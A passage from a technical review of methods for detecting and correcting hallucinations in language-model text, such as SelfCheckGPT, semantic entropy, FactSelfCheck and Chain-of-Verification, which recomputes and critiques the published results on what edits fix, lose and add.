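The largest entry is the 788 sentences that the check would leave alone. Some of them were surely false, but the main results don't include the number, so we can't calculate what share of ChatGPT's errors the method caught. The even split is also an assumption. If the original was true in every pair where the two sentences weren't both false, the edits would affect about 52 true sentences and 90 false ones.

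### What happened to one whole description

The slides show the entire description of Chapais before and after ChatProtect edited it, which gives a better sense of the result than the averages do. ChatProtect shortened the description from eleven sentences and about 210 words to six sentences and about 100 words, and removed all seven mentions of a year.

The edits removed the claims that Chapais sat in the Canadian Senate, chaired the National Battlefields Commission and had a career as a judge. They kept the claims that he published a two-volume history and was a leading authority in his field. They also kept a sentence explaining what the commission did, which is irrelevant now that the text no longer connects him to it.

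Mündler and colleagues present this example under the heading that ChatProtect reduces hallucinations. It may have done so here, but the slides don't mark which of the removed claims were false. A model can correctly state each time that someone sat in the Senate but give different dates. If the judge then deletes the whole sentence, the correct claim about the office is lost too. General praise such as "a leading authority" tends to survive because it is hard to contradict. The short version may be better for someone who wants to publish nothing doubtful, but someone who wants to learn about Chapais and can look up the doubtful details would be better served by the long version with those details marked.

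### Reuse of the sentence pairs in HalluClean

The sentence pairs from the study later became test material for others. Zhao and Zhang (2026), in *HalluClean*, used 300 of them, half contradictory and half not, to test a series of prompts in which a model plans how to compare two texts, carries out the plan, gives a verdict and then revises. They compared it with several simpler prompts, all on GPT-3.5-turbo. The published accuracy and F1 scores determine how many pairs of each kind the model flagged:

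| Prompt | Contradictions caught, of 150 | Consistent pairs wrongly flagged, of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask directly for a yes or no about hallucination | 46 | 4 |
| Describe the task as finding a contradiction | 118 | 18 |
| ChatProtect's explain-then-conclude prompt | 119 | 15 |
| HalluClean's full sequence | 131 | 20 |

Most of the improvement came from telling the model what to look for. The direct prompt asked whether the text contained "hallucinated content", which is a poor description of a conflict between two sentences, and the model missed more than two thirds of the contradictions. One sentence describing the actual task raised the number caught from 46 to 118. Planning and step-by-step reasoning added another 13. The full sequence caught 12 more contradictions than ChatProtect's prompt but raised five more false alarms, so it gave seven more correct verdicts out of 300. Zhao and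 Zhang tested statistical significance only against the direct prompt, so this small lead over ChatProtect could be chance.

They also ran a prompt from SelfCheckGPT, Manakul and colleagues' method of comparing a text with many fresh samples. It scored 12 percent accuracy on the contradiction pairs, where guessing would score about 50. A score so far below chance suggests that the model could tell the pairs apart and that someone read its answers the wrong way round. A yes to the SelfCheckGPT prompt means that the sentence is supported, while a yes to the other prompts means that there is a problem. Reversing the verdicts gives 88 percent, slightly above HalluClean's 87, so the published figure is not evidence that the SelfCheckGPT prompt works badly. The test also used only one context for each sentence, so it did not compare ChatProtect with sampling many whole texts.

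Unlike ChatProtect, HalluClean repairs a contradiction by prompting the model to revise the second text so that it agrees with the first. In one of Zhao and Zhang's examples, Gordon Gollob's career ends with a flying accident in 1944 in the first text and a car accident in 1943 in the second. The model changes the second text to match the first. The procedure doesn't check whether the first text is right. If only the second is right, the revision replaces a true statement with a false one, while deletion would only have removed the true statement.

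HalluClean removed 87.3 percent of the contradictions, compared with 79.3 percent for the ChatProtect prompt. These are the same shares that each prompt detected, 131 and 119 out of 150, so every detected contradiction counted as removed. This is unsurprising, because copying a detail from one text into the other always makes them agree. A second score counted a revision as successful if its BERTScore similarity to a reference text exceeded 0.85. By that measure, the two methods tied at 79.3 percent in the main comparison. But a revision with the wrong year can still closely resemble the reference, so this score is also weak evidence that the repaired fact is true.

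*HalluClean* reused the data and one of the prompts but did not repeat the original experiment. It started from finished sentence pairs and did not extract triples, regenerate sentences or edit whole descriptions over several rounds.

### Later designs

Two methods from 2025 keep ChatProtect's basic idea but change what the model regenerates or which model does it. Neither set of researchers tested ChatProtect itself.

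In *Consistency Is the Key*, Gupta, Panicker and colleagues (2025) replaced the triples with questions. Their program, ConFactCheck, marks the names, numbers and other key facts in a sentence, and a small model writes a question for each. A language model answers the questions, and GPT-4.1-mini checks whether each answer matches the original. In their example, a sentence gives the years of Argentina's World Cup victories as 1978, 1986 and 2006. The answers about the country and the competition match, but the answer about the years has 2022 in place of 2006. The check can therefore flag only the years, which might have saved some of what ChatProtect removed from the Chapais description.

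In its second stage, ConFactCheck examines the answers that match. If the model's five most likely tokens had similar probabilities, ConFactCheck treats the fact as a guess and flags it anyway. This check uses information that comparing two texts leaves out, but it requires token probabilities, which some commercial services do not provide.

Gupta and colleagues tested ConFactCheck with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on three sets of questions and on biographies written by GPT-3. On the biographies, ConFactCheck's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.86 with Llama and 0.85 with Qwen, while SelfCheckGPT's prompt-based version scored 0.92 and 0.90. Guessing would score about 0.73. On the question sets, ConFactCheck scored higher in three of the six comparisons, lower in two and the same in one.

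Two features of the setup affect how far these results apply to a model that checks itself. Llama and Qwen did not write the biographies they checked, so that test was not self-checking. On the question sets, the models checked their own answers, but they generated those answers at temperature 1 and answered the checking questions at a low temperature. Some of the original errors would have been random sampling errors, which the model's most likely answer could expose. A text written at a low temperature would contain fewer of these errors.

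The second design brings in other models. Goel, Schwartz and Qi (2025), in *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency*, argue that a check based on one model misses that model's confident errors. Their program, Finch-Zk, rewords the request in several ways, collects answers from different models, and has a judge compare each sentence with each answer. Each sentence's score is a weighted average in which a contradiction counts as 1, insufficient information as 0.5 and support as 0.

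The Finch-Zk study compared the method's verdicts with human labels of factual accuracy on FELM, a set of 847 questions and responses. The ChatProtect study did not make this comparison, though it also used different texts and models. For individual sentences, Finch-Zk had a precision of 45.8 percent, a recall of 53.1 percent and an F1 of 49.2 percent. More than half of the sentences it flagged were therefore correct according to the annotators, and it missed nearly half of the false ones. A method with an F1 of 80 percent at recognising contradictions could still score much lower at recognising falsehoods.

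Using several models helped less than one might expect from the argument for it. When Goel and colleagues drew samples only from Claude 4 Sonnet, the F1 fell from 49.2 to just 48.5 percent for sentences and from 65.1 to 62.0 percent for whole responses.

Finch-Zk then rewrites the flagged sentences, giving the editing model a summary of the conflict, and finally revises the whole response using the other models' answers. On GPQA-diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions, this raised the number of correct answers from 142 to 150 for Claude 4 Sonnet and from 135 to 152 for Llama 4 Maverick. For Llama, a vote among different models' answers got 146 questions right without sentence-level editing, so much of the gain may have come from access to those answers.

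Goel and colleagues also had a language model grade the full responses, using the explanations supplied with the questions. It rated 90.9 percent of Llama's revised responses as accurate, but only 76.8 percent had the right final answer. At least 14 percent of the responses were therefore rated accurate despite a wrong final answer, unless the program that read the final answers missed some correct ones.

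## Experiments on detection: comparing a text with many fresh samples

ChatProtect rewrites one sentence at a time, given the earlier text. SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul and colleagues tested in 2023, instead repeats the original request many times and compares every sentence of the original text with all the new texts. Many later detection studies use its method, its data or both.

### How SelfCheckGPT scores a sentence

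The user sends the model the request that produced the text another *N* times. A program then compares sentence *i* with each sample *n* and gives a number $x_i^n$, from 0 if the sample supports the sentence to 1 if it doesn't. The sentence's score is the average:

$$S(i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} x_i^n.$$

If 15 of 20 samples fail to support a sentence and the other five support it, the score is 0.75.

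Manakul and colleagues compared the text with the samples in five ways. One variant uses natural language inference, and another uses a yes-or-no prompt to a language model. The BERTScore variant finds the most similar sentence in each sample and subtracts the average similarity from 1. In the question variant, one program writes multiple-choice questions about the sentence and another answers them, first from the original text and then from each sample, and the score rises with the number of answers that differ. The simplest variant counts how often each word occurs in the samples and the original, and judges the sentence by its rarest word. For example, a year that appears in the original but in none of the samples would make a sentence look suspect.

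### The 238 biographies

To test these variants, Manakul and colleagues had GPT-3 write Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people. They chose 238 subjects from the longest fifth of the articles in a Wikipedia dataset, to avoid very obscure ones. Annotators labelled all 1,908 sentences: 761 had major inaccuracies, 631 had minor ones and 516 were accurate. Nearly 73 percent of the sentences contained inaccuracies, and 32 of the passages were entirely invented.

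The labels contain some noise. Two people labelled 201 of the sentences, and the harsher label was used when they disagreed. Their agreement on whether a sentence was true or false was substantial (a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, on a scale of 0 to 100, with 20 samples per passage.

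| Method | Finding false sentences | Finding true sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 73.0 | 27.0 |
| GPT-3's own token probabilities, averaged | 83.2 | 54.0 |
| BERTScore | 82.0 | 44.2 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 84.3 | 48.1 |
| Rarest word | 85.6 | 58.5 |
| Natural language inference | 92.5 | 66.1 |
| Yes-or-no prompt | 93.4 | 67.1 |

Looking for the rarest word takes the least computation but worked better than BERTScore. Methods that compare meaning worked best, and the small inference model scored within about a point of the prompt.

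In the top result, ChatGPT judged text that GPT-3 had written, so it isn't pure self-checking. When GPT-3 judged its own text using four samples, the average scores of whole passages correlated at 0.73 with the human labels, compared with 0.76 when ChatGPT was the judge and used the same number of samples. The two judges gave different answers in 18 percent of these comparisons, so some of the error in a score comes from the judge and not from the samples.

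### Why a score of 93 is less impressive than it looks

Since guessing already earns 73 points on this dataset, all real differences between methods have to fit into the remaining 27.

The high share of errors also inflates precision. If a check flags 80 percent of false sentences and 20 percent of true ones, 92 percent of its flags would be correct on text like these biographies. That figure would fall to 53 percent if 22 percent of the sentences were false, and to 17 percent if 5 percent were.

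Manakul and colleagues also set the harder task of finding sentences with major inaccuracies in the 206 passages that weren't wholly invented. Such sentences made up 30 percent of the sentences in those passages, and the prompt variant scored 53.2. The lower share of targets explains part of the drop, but the task also requires telling major errors from minor ones.

They then replaced the 20 samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article. This raised the score from 53.2 to 65.3 on the harder task, but only from 93.4 to 93.6 on the main task. The main task is therefore a poor way to choose between good detectors, since even the real article barely improved the score.

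### Semantic entropy

SelfCheckGPT compares the samples with one particular sentence, whereas *semantic entropy* measures how much the samples differ in meaning from one another. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues extended it to longer text in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024).

The model first answers a question *K* times. A program groups two answers together if each entails the other. "She died in 1932" and "Her death came in 1932" belong together. "She died on 4 March 1932" belongs in another group, because it entails the other two but they don't entail the exact day. If group *k* holds a share $p_k$ of the answers, the semantic entropy is

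$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k.$$

Suppose the model gives five answers about when the Varnholt Bridge closed to cars: "1974", "in 1974", "it closed in 1974", "1976" and "1971". Grouped by meaning, the answers split 60, 20 and 20 percent, so the entropy is 0.95 using natural logarithms. It would be 0 if all five answers had the same meaning and 1.61 if all five had different meanings. Comparing exact wording would also give 1.61 here, because no two answers are worded the same.

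The entropy is calculated over all the answers to a question, so it can be low even if the answer under test differs from all the others. If the text gives 1976 and four other answers give 1974, the entropy of all five is only 0.50, but SelfCheckGPT would give the sentence its highest score because none of the other four supports it.

A biography contains many claims, so two samples of it will almost never mean exactly the same thing, and grouping whole texts wouldn't work. Farquhar and colleagues therefore have a language model split the text into claims and write questions that each claim could answer. For the claim that Lindqvist died on 4 March 1932, one question might be "When did Marta Lindqvist die?" The original model answers each question several times. The program computes the entropy of the new answers together with the original claim and averages it over the questions about that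 claim. A high average marks the claim as suspect. Using several questions per claim reduces the effect of one badly worded question, but it multiplies the number of answers the model has to write.

Semantic entropy does well on short questions. *Decoding Memories* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared several detectors using Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B on four sets of 400 questions. Semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.86, while SelfCheckGPT's was between 0.61 and 0.75. A version of semantic entropy that needs no token probabilities did equally well, so the method can also be used with services that return only text.

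### From sentences to single facts

A score for a whole sentence doesn't show which part is wrong. Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *FactSelfCheck*, score each fact separately. A language model breaks the text into triples like ChatProtect's. In the simplest variant, the model also extracts triples from every sample, and a fact's score is the share of samples that lack it:

$$H(f) = 1 - \frac{\text{number of samples containing } f}{\text{number of samples}}.$$

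Exact matching misses facts that a sample states in different words, so another variant prompts the model with one fact and one sample to check whether the sample supports the fact.

The first sentence of one GPT-3 biography describes Kenan Hasagić as a Bosnian professional footballer, born on 28 April 1988, who plays in midfield for Željezničar. SelfCheckGPT gave this sentence the worst possible score, 1.0. FactSelfCheck gave his nationality 0.00, his profession 0.20, his position 0.55 and his birth date 1.00. Hasagić is a Bosnian goalkeeper born on 1 February 1980, so an editor could use the fact scores to tell which details to keep and which to check.

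Sawczyn and colleagues built a second test set because the GPT-3 biographies were the only existing set designed for methods that need many samples. It contains 460 answers by GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B to varied requests for information, with 20 new samples for each answer. The answers contain 5,660 sentences, of which 21.7 percent are false. To compare their method with SelfCheckGPT, they gave each sentence the score of its most suspect fact.

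| Method | Biographies: finding false sentences | Varied set: finding false sentences | Varied set: finding true sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 72.96 | 21.70 | 78.30 |
| SelfCheckGPT, prompt | 93.60 | 46.91 | 88.39 |
| SelfCheckGPT, inference | 92.50 | 32.58 | 85.64 |
| FactSelfCheck, asking about support | 92.45 | 42.80 | 86.15 |
| FactSelfCheck, exact matching | 88.48 | 48.52 | 80.21 |

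FactSelfCheck's best scores, 92.45 on the biographies and 48.52 on the varied set, come from different variants. The variant that asks about support fell almost 50 points, from 92.45 to 42.80. The score for guessing fell by 51 points between the two sets, but the two drops can't simply be subtracted, because a good detector loses fewer points than a random one when errors become rarer.

A rough calculation can separate the two causes if we assume that the scores of true and false sentences follow bell curves of equal width. A detector that gets 92.45 when 73 percent of sentences are false would then get about 61 when 22 percent are. The lower share of false sentences would therefore explain about 31 of the lost points, and weaker detection would explain the other 18. SelfCheckGPT's prompt variant also lost about 19 points more than the lower share of false sentences would explain.

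Some of the weaker detection may be due to the data. The varied set includes many lists, and facts are harder to extract from its sentences. OpenAI had also withdrawn the version of GPT-3.5 that wrote some of the answers, so the samples compared with those answers came from a later version.

The 48.52 for exact matching may be inflated. Sawczyn and colleagues warn that a detector that gives every sentence the same score can still get a high area under the precision-recall curve if the software draws a straight line from 100 percent precision at zero recall to the detector's only real point. On the varied set, such a detector would score 61 points without distinguishing true sentences from false ones. Exact matching gives many facts the maximum score, because any difference in a triple counts as a miss. It was also barely better than guessing at finding true sentences. SelfCheckGPT's prompt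 variant has more convincing results on this set because it did well at finding both true and false sentences.

### Mathematics

*SelfCheckAgent* (Muhammed, Rabby and Auer, 2025) applied the same approach to 998 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for secondary-school students. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, answered each problem five times, and the researchers tested whether the samples revealed errors in one of the answers. The model was wrong on 861 problems, so guessing would score about 86 at finding wrong answers and 14 at finding right ones.

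| Comparison method | Finding wrong answers | Finding right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 86.3 | 13.7 |
| Natural language inference | 87.6 | 17.5 |
| Prompt, GPT-4o reasoning step by step | 94.9 | 30.6 |
| Prompt, GPT-3.5 | 95.7 | 57.0 |

The best score for finding wrong answers is higher than the best score on the biographies in Manakul and colleagues' study, but this reflects how often GPT-4o was wrong. The score for finding right answers, which has far more room to vary, is lower than on the biographies. The inference model scored close to chance on both measures, although it had done nearly as well as the prompt on the biographies.

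Mathematical solutions are hard to compare as text. Two correct solutions can use different methods, so neither supports the other's individual steps. A wrong solution can also share most of its steps with a right one. Every answer in this competition is a whole number from 0 to 999, so comparing only the final answers would avoid both problems. This wouldn't work for a proof, which has no final answer to compare.

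### Tests on small open models

Several recent studies tested detectors on small models that people can run themselves. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) compared six detectors on 600 answers from four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. The questions came from TruthfulQA (questions that target popular misconceptions), Natural Questions (real Google searches) and ARC-Challenge (multiple-choice science questions for schoolchildren).

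Self-consistency over five samples had a pooled AUROC of 0.64, compared with 0.69 for asking the model to rate its own answer. The order reversed when Cherif averaged the results for each model and question set, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. These results don't show that writing new versions works better than plain self-critique on models this small.

Semantic entropy was slightly higher for right answers than for wrong ones, the opposite of what the method assumes. Cherif attributes this to the small models repeating common misconceptions when they were wrong but phrasing right answers in varied ways. Cherif reversed the scores before reporting an AUROC of 0.53. Someone checking a new text has no labels and couldn't know to reverse the scores, so the AUROC in practice is 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

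The pooled numbers also mix very different tasks. The models were wrong on 93 percent of the TruthfulQA questions, 74 percent of the Natural Questions and 2.5 percent of the ARC questions. A detector could do well on the pool by giving multiple-choice answers lower scores, without recognising any errors. Within each set, self-consistency had an AUROC of 0.68 on TruthfulQA, 0.64 on Natural Questions and 0.93 on ARC, though the ARC figure is based on only five wrong answers.

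Base rates also make it hard to reuse a threshold. Cherif chose thresholds on one question set and applied them to another. Thresholds from TruthfulQA gave an average F1 of 0.06 on ARC, because they flagged far too many right answers. On TruthfulQA itself they gave 0.85, but flagging every answer would have given 0.96.

The same caution applies to ConFactCheck, the program by Gupta and colleagues that asks a question about each key fact. They ran it on three sizes of Microsoft's Phi-3 model and concluded that detection was similar across sizes. On Natural Questions, its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.69 for the smallest model and 0.71 for the largest. But the smallest model was wrong 65 percent of the time and the largest 54 percent, so guessing would have scored 0.65 and 0.54. The check therefore worked considerably better on the largest model, where it beat guessing by 17 points,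 compared with 4 on the smallest.

Gupta and colleagues also tested whether it matters which words the questions target. Choosing words at random gave almost the same results as choosing names, dates and numbers, with differences of at most 0.02. The benefit of ConFactCheck therefore seems to come more from asking separate questions about a sentence than from identifying its key facts.

### Using the text that follows

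False sentences tend to be followed by more false sentences. Once a model has falsely written that someone was a politician, it may also invent an election. *Enhancing Hallucination Detection via Future Context* (2025) describes a detection method that uses this tendency. A model writes several possible next sentences after the one being tested, and the judge uses them as additional context. Obvious errors in these continuations are further evidence that the tested sentence is false.

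Adding four continuations improved most results in tests with Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Averaged over six datasets, AUROC rose by 0.6 to 3.0 points out of 100 for SelfCheckGPT and by 2.3 to 5.9 points for a version of ChatProtect's contradiction check, depending on the model. Four of the six datasets come from the ChatProtect study and count every contradicted sentence as false, so part of the improvement is in finding contradictions, not necessarily falsehoods.

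On the GPT-3 biographies, SelfCheckGPT without continuations had an AUROC of only 0.49 to 0.67 in this study, lower than the original result. The set-up was very different, so this is weak evidence about how the original method performs. The three small models supplied the samples, four for each text, in place of GPT-3. Their samples averaged 34 to 39 tokens, compared with about 185 for a whole biography, so they could cover few of its claims. The result shows that SelfCheckGPT depends on samples that are long enough and come from a suitable model.

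The models in these tests had at most about 14 billion parameters. The SimpleQA re-check by Kalai and colleagues covered much larger and more recent models, but only on short questions, so it doesn't show how well the method works on long texts by those models.

### The cost of many samples

Checking an average GPT-3 biography with SelfCheckGPT takes 20 new samples and 160 comparisons, since the prompt compares each of about eight sentences with every sample. At 2023 prices, the comparisons for all 238 biographies cost around $200 with GPT-3 as the judge and $20 with ChatGPT. A biography contains about 23 distinct facts, so checking each fact against every sample takes roughly 470 calls, besides writing the samples. FactSelfCheck's exact matching needs only about 30 calls, because a program compares the triples.

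The easiest way to reduce computation is to draw fewer samples. With ChatGPT as the judge, four samples gave a correlation of 0.76 with the human labels of whole biographies, and 20 samples gave 0.78. Sawczyn and colleagues also found that most of the improvement on the biographies came from the first five samples.

A user can also generate shorter samples. For descriptions written by ChatGPT, continuations from Llama 3.1 averaged 43 tokens, while complete new samples averaged 318. *Enhancing Hallucination Detection via Future Context* reports cases in which using fewer complete samples and more continuations gave the same or better detection with fewer tokens. ConFactCheck uses no complete samples and averaged 3.8 calls per item on Natural Questions, where SelfCheckGPT used 20 samples. It saved proportionally less time, taking 9.5 seconds per item on Llama 3.1 compared with 13.4 for SelfCheckGPT's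 prompt variant.

Gao and colleagues kept the samples but avoided repeating computation. Answers to the same question often begin with the same words, such as "The capital of Brazil is". As long as a new answer matches the beginning of an earlier one, the model's probabilities for the next token are the same, so the software can reuse them. This doesn't change the distribution of the answers. On one set of questions, it let Llama 2 skip 57 percent of its token computations.

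They then made unimportant words less random so that more answers would match. The full system ran 1.9 to 2.8 times faster, and the detectors' average AUROC changed by between −0.5 and +1.3 points out of 100. The system uses more memory and requires control over the software that runs the model. It should also help less with long texts, since two samples usually diverge early and the software can't reuse anything after that point.

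Another option is to use the checks that need more computation only on risky answers. Cherif proposed a program that estimates the risk from features such as an answer's length and subject, and sends 40 percent of answers to a small inference model that needs no new samples. He estimated that this would reduce computation by a factor of about 1.7 compared with self-evaluation, but lower the AUROC from 0.69 to 0.63. The estimate is optimistic because he assumed that the program sorts the answers well.

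### From detection scores to a corrected text

Editing a text requires choosing a threshold and deleting or rewriting whatever scores above it. Two checks with the same AUROC or area under the precision-recall curve can lead to very different edited texts.

Sawczyn and colleagues tested FactSelfCheck on 5,488 facts extracted from the GPT-3 biographies. GPT-4o marked a fact as false if the real Wikipedia biography didn't support it, so any true facts that Wikipedia left out would count as false. At the chosen threshold, FactSelfCheck flagged 3,530 of the 3,705 false facts, but also 832 of the 1,783 true ones. By these counts, deleting every flagged fact would raise the share of true facts from 32 to 84 percent, but it would remove almost half of the true facts and leave only a fifth of all the original facts.

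The threshold of 0.3 flags any fact that more than 30 percent of the samples fail to support, including true facts that the samples leave out. Sawczyn and colleagues chose this threshold because it gave the highest F1 on the same biographies, where flagging too many facts lowers precision only slightly. If the same flagging rates applied to a text with 1,000 facts, of which 50 were false, the check would flag about 48 false facts and 443 true ones. Deleting the flagged facts would remove about nine true facts for every false one.

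If the model rewrites the flagged facts instead, the detection score doesn't measure whether the replacements are true. It also doesn't count errors that an edit introduces elsewhere in the text, so Sawczyn and colleagues tested correction separately by having GPT-4o revise the biographies.

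## Experiments on correcting whole texts: what is fixed, lost and added

Researchers have to count a text's true and false claims before and after revision to find out whether correction improves it, but few studies count both.

### Telling the model which facts are wrong

Sawczyn and colleagues asked GPT-4o to correct each sentence of the GPT-3 biographies or leave it unchanged, using only its memory. In one condition, GPT-4o saw just the original request and the biography. In another, it also received the sentences that SelfCheckGPT had flagged, and in a third, it received the individual facts that FactSelfCheck had flagged. GPT-4o then judged every revised sentence against the Wikipedia biography. A sentence counted as refused if GPT-4o had declined to correct it, for example for lack of information.

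| What GPT-4o received | Factual | Non-factual | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biography only | 23% | 74% | 4% |
| Biography and flagged sentences | 25% | 70% | 5% |
| Biography and flagged facts | 31% | 64% | 5% |

Telling GPT-4o which facts were wrong raised the share of factual sentences by 35.5 percent compared with the first condition, a gain of about eight percentage points. Telling it only which sentences were wrong raised the share by 10.6 percent, or about two points, and GPT-4o had to guess which detail in each sentence was wrong. Nearly two thirds of the sentences were still false in the best condition.

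The first condition is a revision without hints, not the unedited text, so the experiment doesn't show how much any revision improved the biographies. Human annotators had rated 27 percent of the original sentences as accurate, more than the 23 percent that GPT-4o reached without hints. But the annotators and GPT-4o may have applied different standards, so this doesn't prove that the revision made the biographies less accurate.

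The lists also contained mistakes. In the detection test, about one in five of the facts that FactSelfCheck flagged were true, and the published results don't show how many of those true facts GPT-4o changed. GPT-4o is also much stronger than GPT-3, so some of the improvement probably came from its greater knowledge, an advantage that a model correcting its own text would not have.

Using Wikipedia as the reference also affects the scores. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports that Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the biography claims that web pages supported. Two methods scored lower than the unmodified model when the web was the reference, but higher when Wikipedia was.

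### Chain-of-Verification

A list of wrong facts tells the model what to change but not what to write instead. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, had the model collect new answers before revising. One model does all the work:

1. It drafts an answer. Asked for politicians born in New York, ChatGPT included Hillary Clinton in its list.
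2. It reads the draft and writes questions that test the claims, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
3. It answers the questions. ChatGPT now correctly gave Chicago.
4. It compares the answers with the draft.
5. It writes a final version that takes any conflicts into account.

The main experiments used Llama 65B, an open model from 2023, with greedy decoding, so sending the same request again would have reproduced the same draft. The method gets different answers by asking different questions, whereas SelfCheckGPT relies on random variation.

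Asking different questions can help because a model may know a fact and still fail to use it in a longer answer. Only about 17 percent of the people Llama listed as born in a given city belonged on the list, but it answered about 70 percent of the individual questions about birthplaces correctly. The gap isn't purely a gain in accuracy, because listing people born in a city is a different task from naming a person's birthplace. The second task is probably easier because biographies in the training text usually state where their subject was born.

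### Why the model should not see its draft

Dhuliawala and colleagues compared several ways of answering the questions. In the joint version, the model writes the questions and answers together in a prompt that includes the draft, so it can copy the draft's mistakes. In the two-step version, the model answers the questions in a new prompt without the draft. The factored version gives each question its own prompt, so one wrong answer can't influence the next.

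They tested these versions on 56 requests to list people of a given profession born in a given city, and checked the lists against Wikidata, a public database. The table gives averages per list.

| Version | Right entries | Wrong entries | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 0.59 | 2.95 | 17% |
| Joint | 0.41 | 0.98 | 29% |
| Two-step | 0.38 | 0.68 | 36% |
| Factored | 0.38 | 0.79 | 32% |

Most of the reduction in wrong entries occurred even when the model could see its draft. Hiding the draft reduced wrong entries further, from 0.98 to 0.68 per list, with almost no additional loss of right entries. The two-step and factored versions differed by about six entries across all 56 lists, too few to show which is better.

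Across all the lists, the two-step version removed about 127 wrong entries and 12 right ones. Dhuliawala and colleagues describe the loss of right entries as relatively small, but those 12 were more than a third of the right entries. A user who asked for several politicians would get about one name, and it would still be wrong more often than right.

On a harder set of 55 requests based on Wikipedia categories, such as orchids found only in Vietnam, the share of correct entries rose from 12 percent in the drafts to 15 percent with the joint version and 22 percent with the factored version. The joint version also cut the number of correct entries almost in half, from 0.55 to 0.30 per list. The factored version apparently kept nearly all of them (0.52 per list), although its published counts don't quite match its published precision of 22 percent.

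The wording of the questions also matters. Open questions gave the factored version its 22 percent on this set, while yes-or-no questions gave 19 percent. Dhuliawala and colleagues noticed in examples from ChatGPT that the model tended to agree with the fact in a yes-or-no question, whether or not it was true. Such a question shows the model the claim that the separate prompt was supposed to hide. In the joint version, where the model could see the claim anyway, both kinds of question gave 15 percent.

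Revision can also add correct information. On 418 questions with several short answers, such as who invented the printing press and in what year, the factored version raised precision from 40 to 50 percent and recall from 38 to 46 percent. Deleting wrong answers can raise precision but not recall, so some final versions must have contained correct answers that the drafts lacked.

### Chain-of-Verification on biographies

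For longer text, Dhuliawala and colleagues had Llama write biographies and scored them with FactScore, which automatically splits a text into facts and checks each one against retrieved passages. They also tested a version with an explicit cross-check, in which the model compares each answer with the draft in a separate prompt before revising. The last two columns below are estimates, calculated by multiplying the average number of facts by the average share supported.

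| Version | Facts per biography | Supported | Supported facts (estimate) | Unsupported facts (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 16.6 | 55.9% | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Joint | 12.8 | 60.8% | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Factored | 11.7 | 63.7% | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Factored with cross-check | 12.3 | 71.4% | 8.8 | 3.5 |

By these estimates, the best version removed half of the unsupported facts and only about 5 percent of the supported ones, a much smaller loss than on the Wikidata lists. Much of this result is due to the cross-check, since the factored version without it left fewer supported facts and more unsupported ones. These are net figures, so a biography could have lost several supported facts and gained others.

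A cross-check can also flag conflicts that don't exist. In an illustration by Dhuliawala and colleagues, the draft says the United States annexed Texas in 1845. The model generates the question of when Texas seceded from Mexico and answers 1836. Dhuliawala and colleagues write that the cross-check should detect an inconsistency, but both dates are correct, because Texas was an independent republic in between. A model that acted on this false conflict would remove or replace a true date.

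With the cross-check, Llama scored higher than ChatGPT (58.7 percent) and even PerplexityAI (61.6 percent), which could search the web. But ChatGPT's biographies contained 34.7 facts on average, about 20 of them supported, and PerplexityAI's contained 40.8, about 25 supported. Llama's contained fewer than nine supported facts on average. ChatGPT's and PerplexityAI's biographies also contained many more errors than Llama's.

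Dhuliawala and colleagues argue that length doesn't explain the scores, since cutting another model's biographies to ten sentences raised its score only from 41.3 to 42.7 percent. But they cut only the ends of the biographies, so the test doesn't show what happens when a model drops the claims it is least sure of.

The method is also limited by what the model knows. In *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, a review of 116 works, Huang (2026) points out that the model answers the verification questions from the same knowledge it used for the draft, so a self-consistent error would appear in both. PerplexityAI remained better than Llama on very rare facts, which a search can find even if the model never learned them.

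### Deleting or rewriting

ChatProtect's edits deleted disputed details, while Chain-of-Verification lets the model rewrite them. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) compared deleting and rewriting on the same answers from RAGTruth, a collection in which models write from supplied documents and human annotators mark every unsupported passage. A verifier compares each claim with the document, so this isn't self-checking, but it shows what happens to a text after a check has flagged part of it.

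A trained detector picked out 916 suspect answers, which a program split into 7,926 claims. The verifier, Qwen 2.5 32B, flagged 3,014 of these as unsupported. One procedure deleted all the flagged claims. Another asked a smaller model to rewrite each one, then rejected any rewrite that introduced names, dates or numbers missing from the document or that failed a second verification. If it rejected a rewrite, it tried to substitute a passage from the document, and if that failed too, it deleted the claim.

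The paper illustrates the difference with the sentence "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison." The document supported the prison term but not the date. Deletion removed both, while rewriting produced "She could face 15 years in prison." However, even the rewriting procedure deleted 1,642 of the 3,014 claims the verifier flagged, more than half. It replaced 913 with an accepted rewrite and 459 with a passage from the document.

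Three language models then judged whether each answer still contained any unsupported content.

| Judge | Unedited | After deletion | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 93.6% | 54.4% | 65.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.4% | 65.3% | 70.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 99.2% | 95.0% | 97.7% |
| Text kept | 100% | 64.3% | 80.1% |

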